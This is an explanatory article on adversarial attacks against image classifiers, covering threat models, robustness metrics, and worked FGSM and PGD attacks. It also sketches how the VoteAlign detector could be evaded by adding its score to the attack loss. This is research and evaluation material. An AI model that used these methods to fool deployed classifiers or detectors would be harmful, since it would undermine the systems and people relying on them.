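# Defences of image classifiers against white-box, untargeted, gradient-based perturbation attacks

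## Adversarial images and the measurement of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Queen Mary University of London's *Visual adversarial attacks and defenses* illustrates this with a photograph of a hare. A network labels the original "hare" and the altered copy, which looks the same, "armadillo". The illustration magnifies the difference by up to twenty times to make it visible.

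Researchers have proposed defences against such changes for more than a decade, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly broke most of them. Defences are usually tested in a narrow setting. The attacker knows the whole model (a white-box attack), succeeds by causing any wrong label (an untargeted attack), may change each image only within a small fixed limit, and finds the change by computing gradients. The setting is narrow so that other people can test and refute a claim that a classifier is robust.

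### What a classifier computes

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a 32 by 32 pixel image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Programs usually divide each number by 255 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a score for each class. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) write this function as f: ℝᵈ → ℝᶜ in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of defended models, where d is the number of pixel values and C is the number of classes. The classifier labels the image with the highest-scoring class.

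A loss function reduces the scores to one number, which is small when the correct class has nearly all the probability and large when it has little. The common choice, cross-entropy, converts the scores z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and takes −log p for the correct class. Suppose a picture of a cat gets the scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. If a small change to the pixels moved the scores to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the loss would rise to 0.90 and the classifier would label the picture "dog".

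The gradient of a classifier's loss lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each number in a chosen set increases slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and changes the weights to lower the loss while holding the images fixed. An attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels and changes the pixels to raise the loss while holding the weights fixed. The same chain-rule calculation yields both gradients. For the simplest classifier, with one score w·x + b, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights w is the image x, and the gradient with respect to the image is w.

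In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) write the pixel gradient of the cross-entropy loss as a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores, with weight p − 1 on the correct class and weight p on each of the others. In the cat example, the weights are −0.33 for cat, +0.24 for dog and +0.09 for ship. A small step along this gradient therefore tends to lower the cat score relative to the other scores, with the closest rival weighted most heavily.

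### How large a change is

The differences between the changed image and the original also form a list, the perturbation, and a norm measures its size:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.

The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest norm that the perturbation may have. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values at once, each by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image.

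If they do, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench sets for images of this size. That budget allows a change of a little over 2 steps in every value, or of half the range in a single value. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports that L2 and L-infinity attacks normally alter all the pixels slightly, like a blur too faint to see, while L1 attacks alter a few pixels heavily and leave something like salt-and-pepper noise.

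Croce and colleagues take their budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same. That choice requires a judgement about what people can still recognise, which differs between kinds of picture. Carlini and colleagues point out that a person can often still read a handwritten digit under L-infinity noise of 0.3 (77 steps), whereas noise of 0.2 makes most small colour photographs unrecognisable. At 0.5 no classifier can do better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey.

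### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers predate the success of deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), presented at a conference in 2013 and put online four years later, introduced the use of gradients. It treated evasion as an optimisation problem in which the attacker follows the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input while staying within a fixed distance of the starting point.

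They mainly attacked a detector of malicious PDF files, but also demonstrated the method on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear classifier on 100 digits to tell a 3 from a 7, then let the attack change an image by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, enough to turn about twenty pixels from black to white. The classifier labelled the altered 3 as a 7, though the image only weakly resembled one.

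Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon in the same year while pursuing a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the object's shape or background to change, but almost nothing visible did. They could find such a change for every network they studied and each image they tried, and they named the results "adversarial examples". In one set of photographs, all correctly labelled at first, every label became "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

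In their comparison, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the MNIST digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy on the attacked digits to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, so testing with random noise is a poor way to judge what an attacker can do.

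Linear classifiers also failed in the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, so the problem is not limited to deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, complained that people were already treating adversarial examples as a flaw of deep networks in particular. Credit for the discovery remains a little unsettled. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives it to Szegedy and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin with that work. It is probably fairest to credit Biggio and colleagues with first using gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers, and Szegedy and colleagues with showing that the change to a photograph could be invisible.

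### Why researchers study it

Security is the obvious reason to defend classifiers against adversarial images. An attacker gains if a filter for indecent images lets one through, or if an ad blocker mistakes an advertisement for ordinary content. Carlini and colleagues are less convinced by the most popular example, an altered road sign that misleads a self-driving car, because few real attackers would profit from it.

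They also value attacks as a test of worst-case reliability. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has roughly a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. A determined search for failures can distinguish the two systems.

The remaining motive is scientific. On some image tasks classifiers are more accurate than people, and yet an attacker can often push the same classifiers down to the level of random guessing with changes that would not trouble a person. Whatever such a classifier does to recognise a cat, it differs from what people do. (People are not wholly immune: Carlini and colleagues mention evidence that some adversarial images mislead them when they have very little time to look.)

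Security is the weakest of these reasons for studying tiny perturbations bounded by a norm. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly. They still defend using them, arguing that a classifier that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

### The standard datasets

Most published robustness figures come from a few collections of labelled images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes two of them. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck", with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so it has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

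ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that made it a standard. In work on robustness, the name usually means ImageNet-1k, a version with 1,000 classes, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) dates this version to 2012. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives the size of the whole dataset as more than 1.2 million images of 256 by 256 pixels. An image of that size has 196,608 colour values, 64 times as many as a CIFAR image, though models differ in the resolution they use. RobustBench sets the L-infinity budget at 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

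### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. The ideal measure of robustness would be the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. There are too many changes to try them all. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 settings, so the number of possible versions of one CIFAR image has about 3,780 digits. Faster exact methods exist, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently) even for very small networks.

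Researchers measure robust accuracy by attacking the test images and finding the share that the classifier still labels correctly. The figure is meaningful only when reported with the attack and the perturbation budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that the classifier's label is correct and that no change within the budget alters it. It is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy under any attack within that budget.

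An invented test with ten images shows how the measures relate. "Right" means that the classifier still gives the correct label.

| Image | Unmodified | Attack A | Attack B | A and B combined | Every allowed change | Proof exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | no |
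| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| 7 | right | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 8 | right | right | right | right | right | no |
| 9 | right | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 10 | right | right | right | right | right | yes |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **60%** | **60%** | **40%** | **30%** | **20%** |

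A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, since anyone can run the altered image through the classifier and check the label. But an attack can fail even when an adversarial version exists, as both attacks did on image 7, so failure does not prove robustness. A correctly run attack can therefore make a classifier look more robust than it is, but never less.

The table also shows why evaluators combine attacks image by image. Attacks A and B each leave 60% of the images correctly classified, so the lower of the two averages is also 60%. But the attacks succeed on different sets of images, and only four images are correctly classified under both. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging.

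Croce and Hein tested a 2019 CIFAR-10 model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Individually, the attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 69.62%, 66.77%, 29.73% and 29.10%. Together they reduced it to 26.93%, so 217 of the 10,000 test images survived the strongest single attack but were misclassified under another. The model's developers had reported 66.9%. The gain from combining attacks is usually smaller, and on another CIFAR-10 model it was a single image. Combining them adds little computation, because AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones.

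When a model also has a certificate, its true robust accuracy lies between the certified lower bound and the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and the proven lower bound was 93.32%, which leaves the robustness of the model on 64 of the 10,000 test images unresolved. The gap is rarely this narrow. Certified accuracy is often far below accuracy under attack, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind.

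*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the AutoAttack results of 186 defended models from RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation budget of 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. Average robust accuracy is 53.44% on CIFAR-10, 32.12% on CIFAR-100 and 46.69% on ImageNet. The ImageNet average compares well with the others partly because its perturbation budget is half as large.

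## What the threat model allows the attacker

Carlini and colleagues ask developers who claim that a classifier is robust to state a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

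The limits also apply to critics of a defence. Suppose the developers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5. A critic who succeeds with an L-infinity change of 0.1 has learned something useful but has not refuted the claim, because such a change to a CIFAR image can have an L2 norm of 5.5.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks in much the same way. It classes adversarial images as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training. Poisoning the training data, slowing the service down and extracting private data are separate attacks, and a defence against adversarial images need not stop them.

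Tests of image classifiers usually add a fourth assumption, about how the attacker searches.

| Part of the threat model | Usual setting | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Any wrong label | One chosen wrong label |
| Knowledge | The whole model and its defence | Only the model's answers |
| Permitted change | A small norm, such as L-infinity 8/255 | Any change that leaves the content recognisable |
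| Method | Gradients | Random search, guesswork, editing by hand |

The threat model limits more than the size of the perturbation. In the usual setting, the attacker is given a starting image from the test set rather than choosing one, and may not flip bits in the stored weights or tamper with the software that feeds the model. However, the attacker may set the pixel values directly, which is generous. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) points out that ordinary JPEG compression can erase a subtle perturbation before the classifier receives the image.

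### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, so it is easier than a targeted attack, which must produce a particular wrong label.

Take an image with correct label y. Let B be the set of images that the attacker may submit in its place, and let c(x′) be the label that the classifier gives to x′. The images that win for an untargeted attacker are W = {x′ in B : c(x′) ≠ y}. Those that win for an attacker with target t are Wₜ = {x′ in B : c(x′) = t}. The classifier gives each image exactly one label, and any label other than y is one of the possible targets, so

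W = ⋃ Wₜ, taken over all t ≠ y.

If a targeted attack can succeed on an image, an untargeted attack can too, because the target is itself a wrong class. An image that withstands every untargeted attack therefore withstands every targeted one. For any network and perturbation budget, untargeted robust accuracy on the test set can never be higher than targeted robust accuracy.

An invented example shows how far apart the figures can be. A classifier with the classes cat, dog, truck and ship correctly labels 100 unmodified photographs of cats. An ideal attacker can do the following within the budget:

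| Number of images | Wrong labels the attacker can produce |
|---|---|
| 60 | none |
| 20 | dog |
| 5 | truck |
| 10 | dog or truck |
| 5 | dog, truck or ship |

Against the same classifier and with the same perturbation budget, an attacker who wants the label "dog" succeeds on 35 of 100 images, one who wants "truck" on 20, and one who wants "ship" on 5. Robust accuracy is therefore 65%, 80% or 95%, depending on the target, and averages 80% if the attacker picks the target at random. An untargeted attacker succeeds on 40 images, so robust accuracy is 60%.

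Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent when a classifier has only two classes. For example, the maker of a malicious program wants a malware detector to label it "benign", which is the only wrong label available.

The inequality holds for the best possible attacks, but an actual search may fail to find them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a defence looks more robust against the stronger attacker. One of its examples is a paper that reports higher accuracy under untargeted attack than under targeted attack. Such a result suggests that the test was faulty, perhaps because the search got stuck.

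Many untargeted attacks lower the score of the correct class, while targeted attacks raise the score of another class. Carlini and colleagues note that targeting every wrong class in turn sometimes works better than lowering the correct class's score. By the proof above, these attempts together amount to an untargeted attack, which requires nine targeted attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

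Early ImageNet papers often reported targeted attacks because of the dataset's labels. ImageNet-1k includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack can succeed by getting one breed of terrier classified as another, a mistake many people would also make. An attacker with a random target usually has to get the terrier classified as something unrelated, such as a teapot. This is a more striking demonstration of an attack but a more lenient test of a defence, so the resulting figures are not comparable with untargeted ones.

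### What "white-box" has to include

Researchers define white-box knowledge in slightly different ways. NIST includes the training data, architecture and training settings, and extends the term to attackers who know what defences are in place. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022), a simulated contest between attackers and defenders, defines it as access to the full gradient of the loss, or to an approximation if the defence obscures the gradient.

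The attacker must be assumed to know every step a defended classifier takes from the pixels to the final answer, including any initial compression or cleaning of the image. If a detector can reject images, the attacker knows its weights and threshold. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker knows the noise distribution and can practise on as many samples as they like, but does not know which noise the defence will draw next.

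Carlini and colleagues take this division from cryptography, where designers following Kerckhoffs' principle assume that an opponent knows how the system works and lacks only a small secret, such as a key. They require the secret to be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by querying the system. Fresh random noise meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector r added to every set of class scores does not, because an attacker with the weights can compute the plain scores f(x), observe f(x) + r, and subtract to recover r.

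Grey-box and black-box attackers know less than white-box attackers. A grey-box attacker, as NIST defines it, might know the model's architecture but not its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs, which may be scores for every class or only the top label. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical.

A classifier that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box attacker with the same aim and budget, because both choose from the same set of permitted images. If the classifier mislabels no image in that set, neither attacker can succeed. The converse does not hold, because a black-box attacker may have missed a mislabelled image in the set.

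Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who is unaware of the defence. Stopping such an attacker is a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner used one in 2017 only to show that some defences failed even against it, and they now discourage others from citing that work as a precedent.

Gilmer and colleagues approach the same issue by asking whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can collect the resulting images and train a detector to recognise them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can design images to evade the detector. Most research on defences assumes that the defender moves first, though many papers on detectors are unclear about the order.

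### VoteAlign

The distinction matters for *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026), which reports one of the best recent results for a detector. Its detector protects CLIP, which labels an image by comparing it with written class names. Three small functions compute scores from CLIP's internal features, and the detector averages them. It raises an alarm only if the average exceeds a threshold and a separate linear classifier also flags the image.

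In Wan and Yang's tests, the attacker has white-box access to the classifier, CLIP, accepts any wrong label and may change each colour value by up to 3/255. The attack optimises only for misclassification, and Wan and Yang run the detectors only after generating the images. The attacker therefore makes no use of the detector, which in practice is close to zero knowledge of the defence.

Against 40 steps of PGD on ImageNet, VoteAlign detected all but one of 3,066 successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. TTP, the best competing defence, detected 95.56% and raised 89 false alarms. Across five attacks, VoteAlign's detection rate was at least 99.48%.

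Two of the five attacks use the same search procedure but maximise different losses, and neither takes detectors into account. From one attack to the other, the detection rate of one rival detector, TTP, fell from 99.77% to 59.08%, and that of another, CSR, fell from 98.79% to 18.55%. Since a change that wasn't aimed at the detectors can lower detection this much, high detection rates on the five attacks are weak evidence of how well a detector would handle an attack designed to evade it.

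VoteAlign raises an alarm only when both the average score and the linear classifier reach their alarm levels. This rule reduces false alarms, but an attacker who knew about it would need only an image that CLIP mislabels and that keeps one of the two below its level. The scoring functions and the linear classifier all have usable gradients, so the attacker could add either score to the loss and search as before. Whether that would succeed within 3/255 is an open question, but Carlini and Wagner broke many earlier detectors, so the precedents are poor for VoteAlign.

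VoteAlign's mathematical limit on false alarms holds whatever method the attacker chooses, because it concerns only normal images. But its guarantee on detection assumes a sample of attacks that resembles future ones, and an attacker who changes method breaks that assumption. Wan and Yang limit their conclusion to "the tested classifier-targeted attacks". On that evidence, VoteAlign is a good filter against attackers who do not know about it or do not adapt to it. The experiments do not measure how well the classifier and detector together would withstand a white-box attacker.

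### Why "gradient-based" is a different kind of limit

The limits on the attacker's aim, knowledge and permitted changes all depend partly on things the attacker doesn't control. The aim depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A company can limit the attacker's knowledge by keeping its weights on its own servers. The changes are loosely restricted because the image must still show what it showed before. Nothing comparable stops an attacker from choosing another search algorithm. The classifier receives only the finished image, so it gives the same wrong label whether the attacker found that image with gradients, by random trial or by luck.

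Carlini and colleagues write that the threat model "must not constrain the approach an attacker takes". They apply this to the length of an attack, because it is hard to imagine someone who can compute 100 steps but not 1,000. The same point applies to the kind of step. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who replaces the gradient step with a random search, repeatedly picking candidate changes at random and keeping the best one, and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged.

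*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that circumvented seven of nine defences from a single conference. It ends with the hope that researchers will stop relying on methods that block only gradient descent. Such a defence may have made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial images, which is called gradient masking.

It is also unclear which attacks count as "gradient-based". An attacker can estimate a gradient from the scores that a model returns, or compute one on a similar model and use the resulting perturbation against the target. A developer who claims robustness to gradient-based attacks should say whether the claim covers these methods.

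There is still a case for stating the narrow claim, because it matches what the experiments tested and other people can check it. It may also be good evidence for a broader claim, because gradient attacks are normally the strongest available to someone who has the model. Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-free attacks to do worse on nearly every image. They report that at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. So if a defence leaves the gradients informative and a well-run gradient attack still fails, other methods will probably fail too.

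Blocking gradients to make attacks take more computation gives little protection in the white-box setting. The attacker has a copy of the model and can run 100,000 queries on it in private, using only some computer time.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a narrow claim of this kind for systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that real intruders have no access to the gradients, so a defence against gradient attacks is hard to justify if it adds a lot of overhead and attractive if it adds none. But it also describes blind changes, which need neither gradients nor queries, as the most practical attack on such systems. If so, the defence without overhead is still preferable, but both kinds protect against a rare type of attacker.

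### The dispute over realism

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. They found many attackers with more freedom. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers cooperate with the attacker.

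They add that a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in every norm.

In a "test set attack", the attacker submits unperturbed images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they reduce clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench mislabels 6.4% of unperturbed images, so the attacker needs about 16 attempts on average. The best undefended classifier mislabels 0.5%, which raises the average to about 200 attempts.

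Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point and set out his own view in the paper. He argues that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and carry them over to other models. He considers it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is either never or always present, and a defence's benefits outweigh its drawbacks once attacks are common enough.

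If a share p of inputs are attacks, the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall when p × (gain in robust accuracy) exceeds (1 − p) × (loss of clean accuracy). For the two CIFAR-10 models above, the loss is 5.9 points, and the gain is about 75 points if attacks reduce the undefended model's accuracy to zero. The defence is then worthwhile when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks, assuming that all mistakes are equally harmful. Few services can expect that many attacks, although a single successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

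There is little evidence about real attackers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently. There were 9,000 such pages in July 2022 according to their slides, but 4,600 according to NIST's account of the case. Among these pages they identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than optimised them.

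This is weaker support for the paper's title than it may seem. The sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so a gradient attack that produced a confident wrong answer would not appear in it. An incident database likewise includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this on a slide near the end of their talk, where they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

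Other critics focus on the attacker's knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues argue that only an insider could have full access to a commercial model, while companies worry mainly about outsiders. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. The objection about insiders is weaker when a product uses a model that anyone can download. For instance, OpenAI has published CLIP's weights, so an outsider has white-box access to any unmodified copy.

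Supporters of the setting mostly accept that it is unrealistic and give other reasons for using it. NIST justifies white-box attacks as a worst-case test. Carlini and colleagues want every evaluation to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker, even if the motive is scientific, because a test against a lazy attacker reveals little about how vulnerable the model is.

A different justification for small norms is that they make the problem precise. It is easy to check whether a pixel has changed by more than 8/255, but there is no formula for whether a picture still shows the same person. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm-bounded task as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 evaluation had proved difficult, as 18 published defences had turned out to be weaker than their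 developers reported. The best solutions also did not seem to carry over to harder problems.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a classifier that fails under small norms will also fail under realistic conditions. This is sound with respect to the size of the permitted change, because an attacker who may make larger changes can still make small ones. It is less convincing about knowledge, because a realistic attacker often lacks the weights and may never find the image that a white-box attacker finds. The argument also does not work in reverse, so a classifier's success under small norms is no evidence that it could withstand the pirate, the spammer or the phone thief.

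Gilmer and colleagues suggest that researchers who keep the small-norm setting should present their defences as contributions to machine learning rather than to security. That seems fair, and the research would lose little by it, since a precise test of worst-case behaviour is useful whether or not real attackers use gradient-based methods.

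## How gradient attacks find a misclassified image

A gradient attack combines thousands of small pixel changes that all push the classifier's scores the same way. Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier computes one score from the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, gives each value a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and labels the image "cat" when the score is positive. The attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

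To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.01 × 8/255 off the score, so together they take off

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the attacker tosses a coin to choose the direction of each change, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift is then

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

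The worst-case change lowers a cat image's score from 0.5 to −0.46. Random changes of the same size almost always leave the score between 0.45 and 0.55.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the worst-case shift as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average weight size. The random shift grows only with the square root of n, so the attacker's advantage over random noise is a factor of √n, which is 55 for a CIFAR image and 443 for a 256 by 256 pixel colour image.

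### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but its loss L changes almost linearly over a small enough region around an image x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and δ is the perturbation, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere from −ε to ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. Making this choice for every pixel value gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

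x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where y is the correct label and sign(·) is +1, −1 or 0. The attack needs only one pass forward through the network to compute the loss and one backward to compute the gradient.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* demonstrates this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network trained on all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

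The paper took this success as evidence that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the assumption behind this explanation is false. Many networks are piecewise linear functions, and the 2019 paper found that a line in the FGSM direction crosses more of the linear pieces than a line in a random direction.

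That conclusion seems too strong, because a line can cross many pieces while the gradient barely changes. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, measured the gradient on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. It changed very little along random directions. Along adversarial directions it changed little between small steps, but the changes added up. So the linear approximation is good enough for designing an attack, but a single large step may overshoot the region where it holds.

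### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Under an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

1. Pick a random image within the budget as the starting point.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
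3. Move every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.
6. If the classifier is still right, restart from another random image.

In symbols, each update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where Π is the projection. It keeps each value within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. For an L2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε.

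A made-up image with two grey pixels, 100 and 200, is enough to show the procedure. The budget is 8 and the step size is 4. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose that the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the correct class is

m(a, b) = 2a + b − ab/2 − 30.

The classifier is wrong when m is positive. If the attacker uses m as the loss, the gradient is (2 − b/2, 1 − a/2).

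| Stage | Pixels | Change (a, b) | Gradient | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 200 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | −30 |
| Random start | 103, 201 | 3, 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | −24.5 |
| After step 1 | 107, 197 | 7, −3 | 3.5, −2.5 | −8.5 |
| Step 2, before projection | 111, 193 | 11, −7 | | |
| Step 2, after projection | 108, 193 | 8, −7 | | +7 |

The second step raises the first pixel to 111, 11 above its original value, so the projection brings it back to 108. The classifier mislabels the resulting image.

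FGSM fails on the same image. Both components of the gradient are positive at the original image, so FGSM adds 8 to each pixel. But raising the second pixel stops increasing m once the first has risen by more than 2, so m falls to −38 and the classifier becomes more certain of the correct label.

PGD can also fail. From a random start at (0, 6), it moves to (−4, 8) and then to (−8, 8), where m is −6. The gradient there points out of the permitted range, so the projection cancels every further step and the search stays in that corner unless it is restarted.

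Mądry and colleagues measured how much extra steps strengthen an attack on a CIFAR-10 model that they had trained to resist attacks. The model's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. On their MNIST model, restarts lowered accuracy more than a longer run did. Accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps, 91.8% under one run of 100 steps and 90.4% under 20 runs of 40 steps.

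The number of steps in a PGD attack is hard to interpret without the step size. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale with a budget of 8, so 20 steps can cross the whole permitted range twice. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) describes the usual step size as the budget divided by the number of steps, which would be 0.4 in this case. With steps of that size, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the budget only if all 20 steps go in the same direction.

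Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the losses at those points were nearly equal. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy Croce and Hein later reduced to 44.04% with AutoAttack. It fails badly for some other models, often because of the loss function the attack maximises.

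### When the loss function defeats the attack

Croce and Hein tested a 2020 CIFAR-10 defence with an improved version of PGD. With cross-entropy as the loss, the attack left the model's accuracy at 89.48%. When they replaced the loss and allowed five random starts, accuracy fell to 0.49%.

Cross-entropy can fail because its gradient vanishes when the classifier is very confident. The earlier cat photograph had scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. Multiplying the classifier's scores by 200 doesn't change the label it gives any image, but it lowers the probability of "dog" for this photograph from 0.24 to about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The weights in the cross-entropy gradient, p − 1 for cat and p for the other classes, are now all zero, so the gradient is zero too and PGD doesn't move from its starting point.

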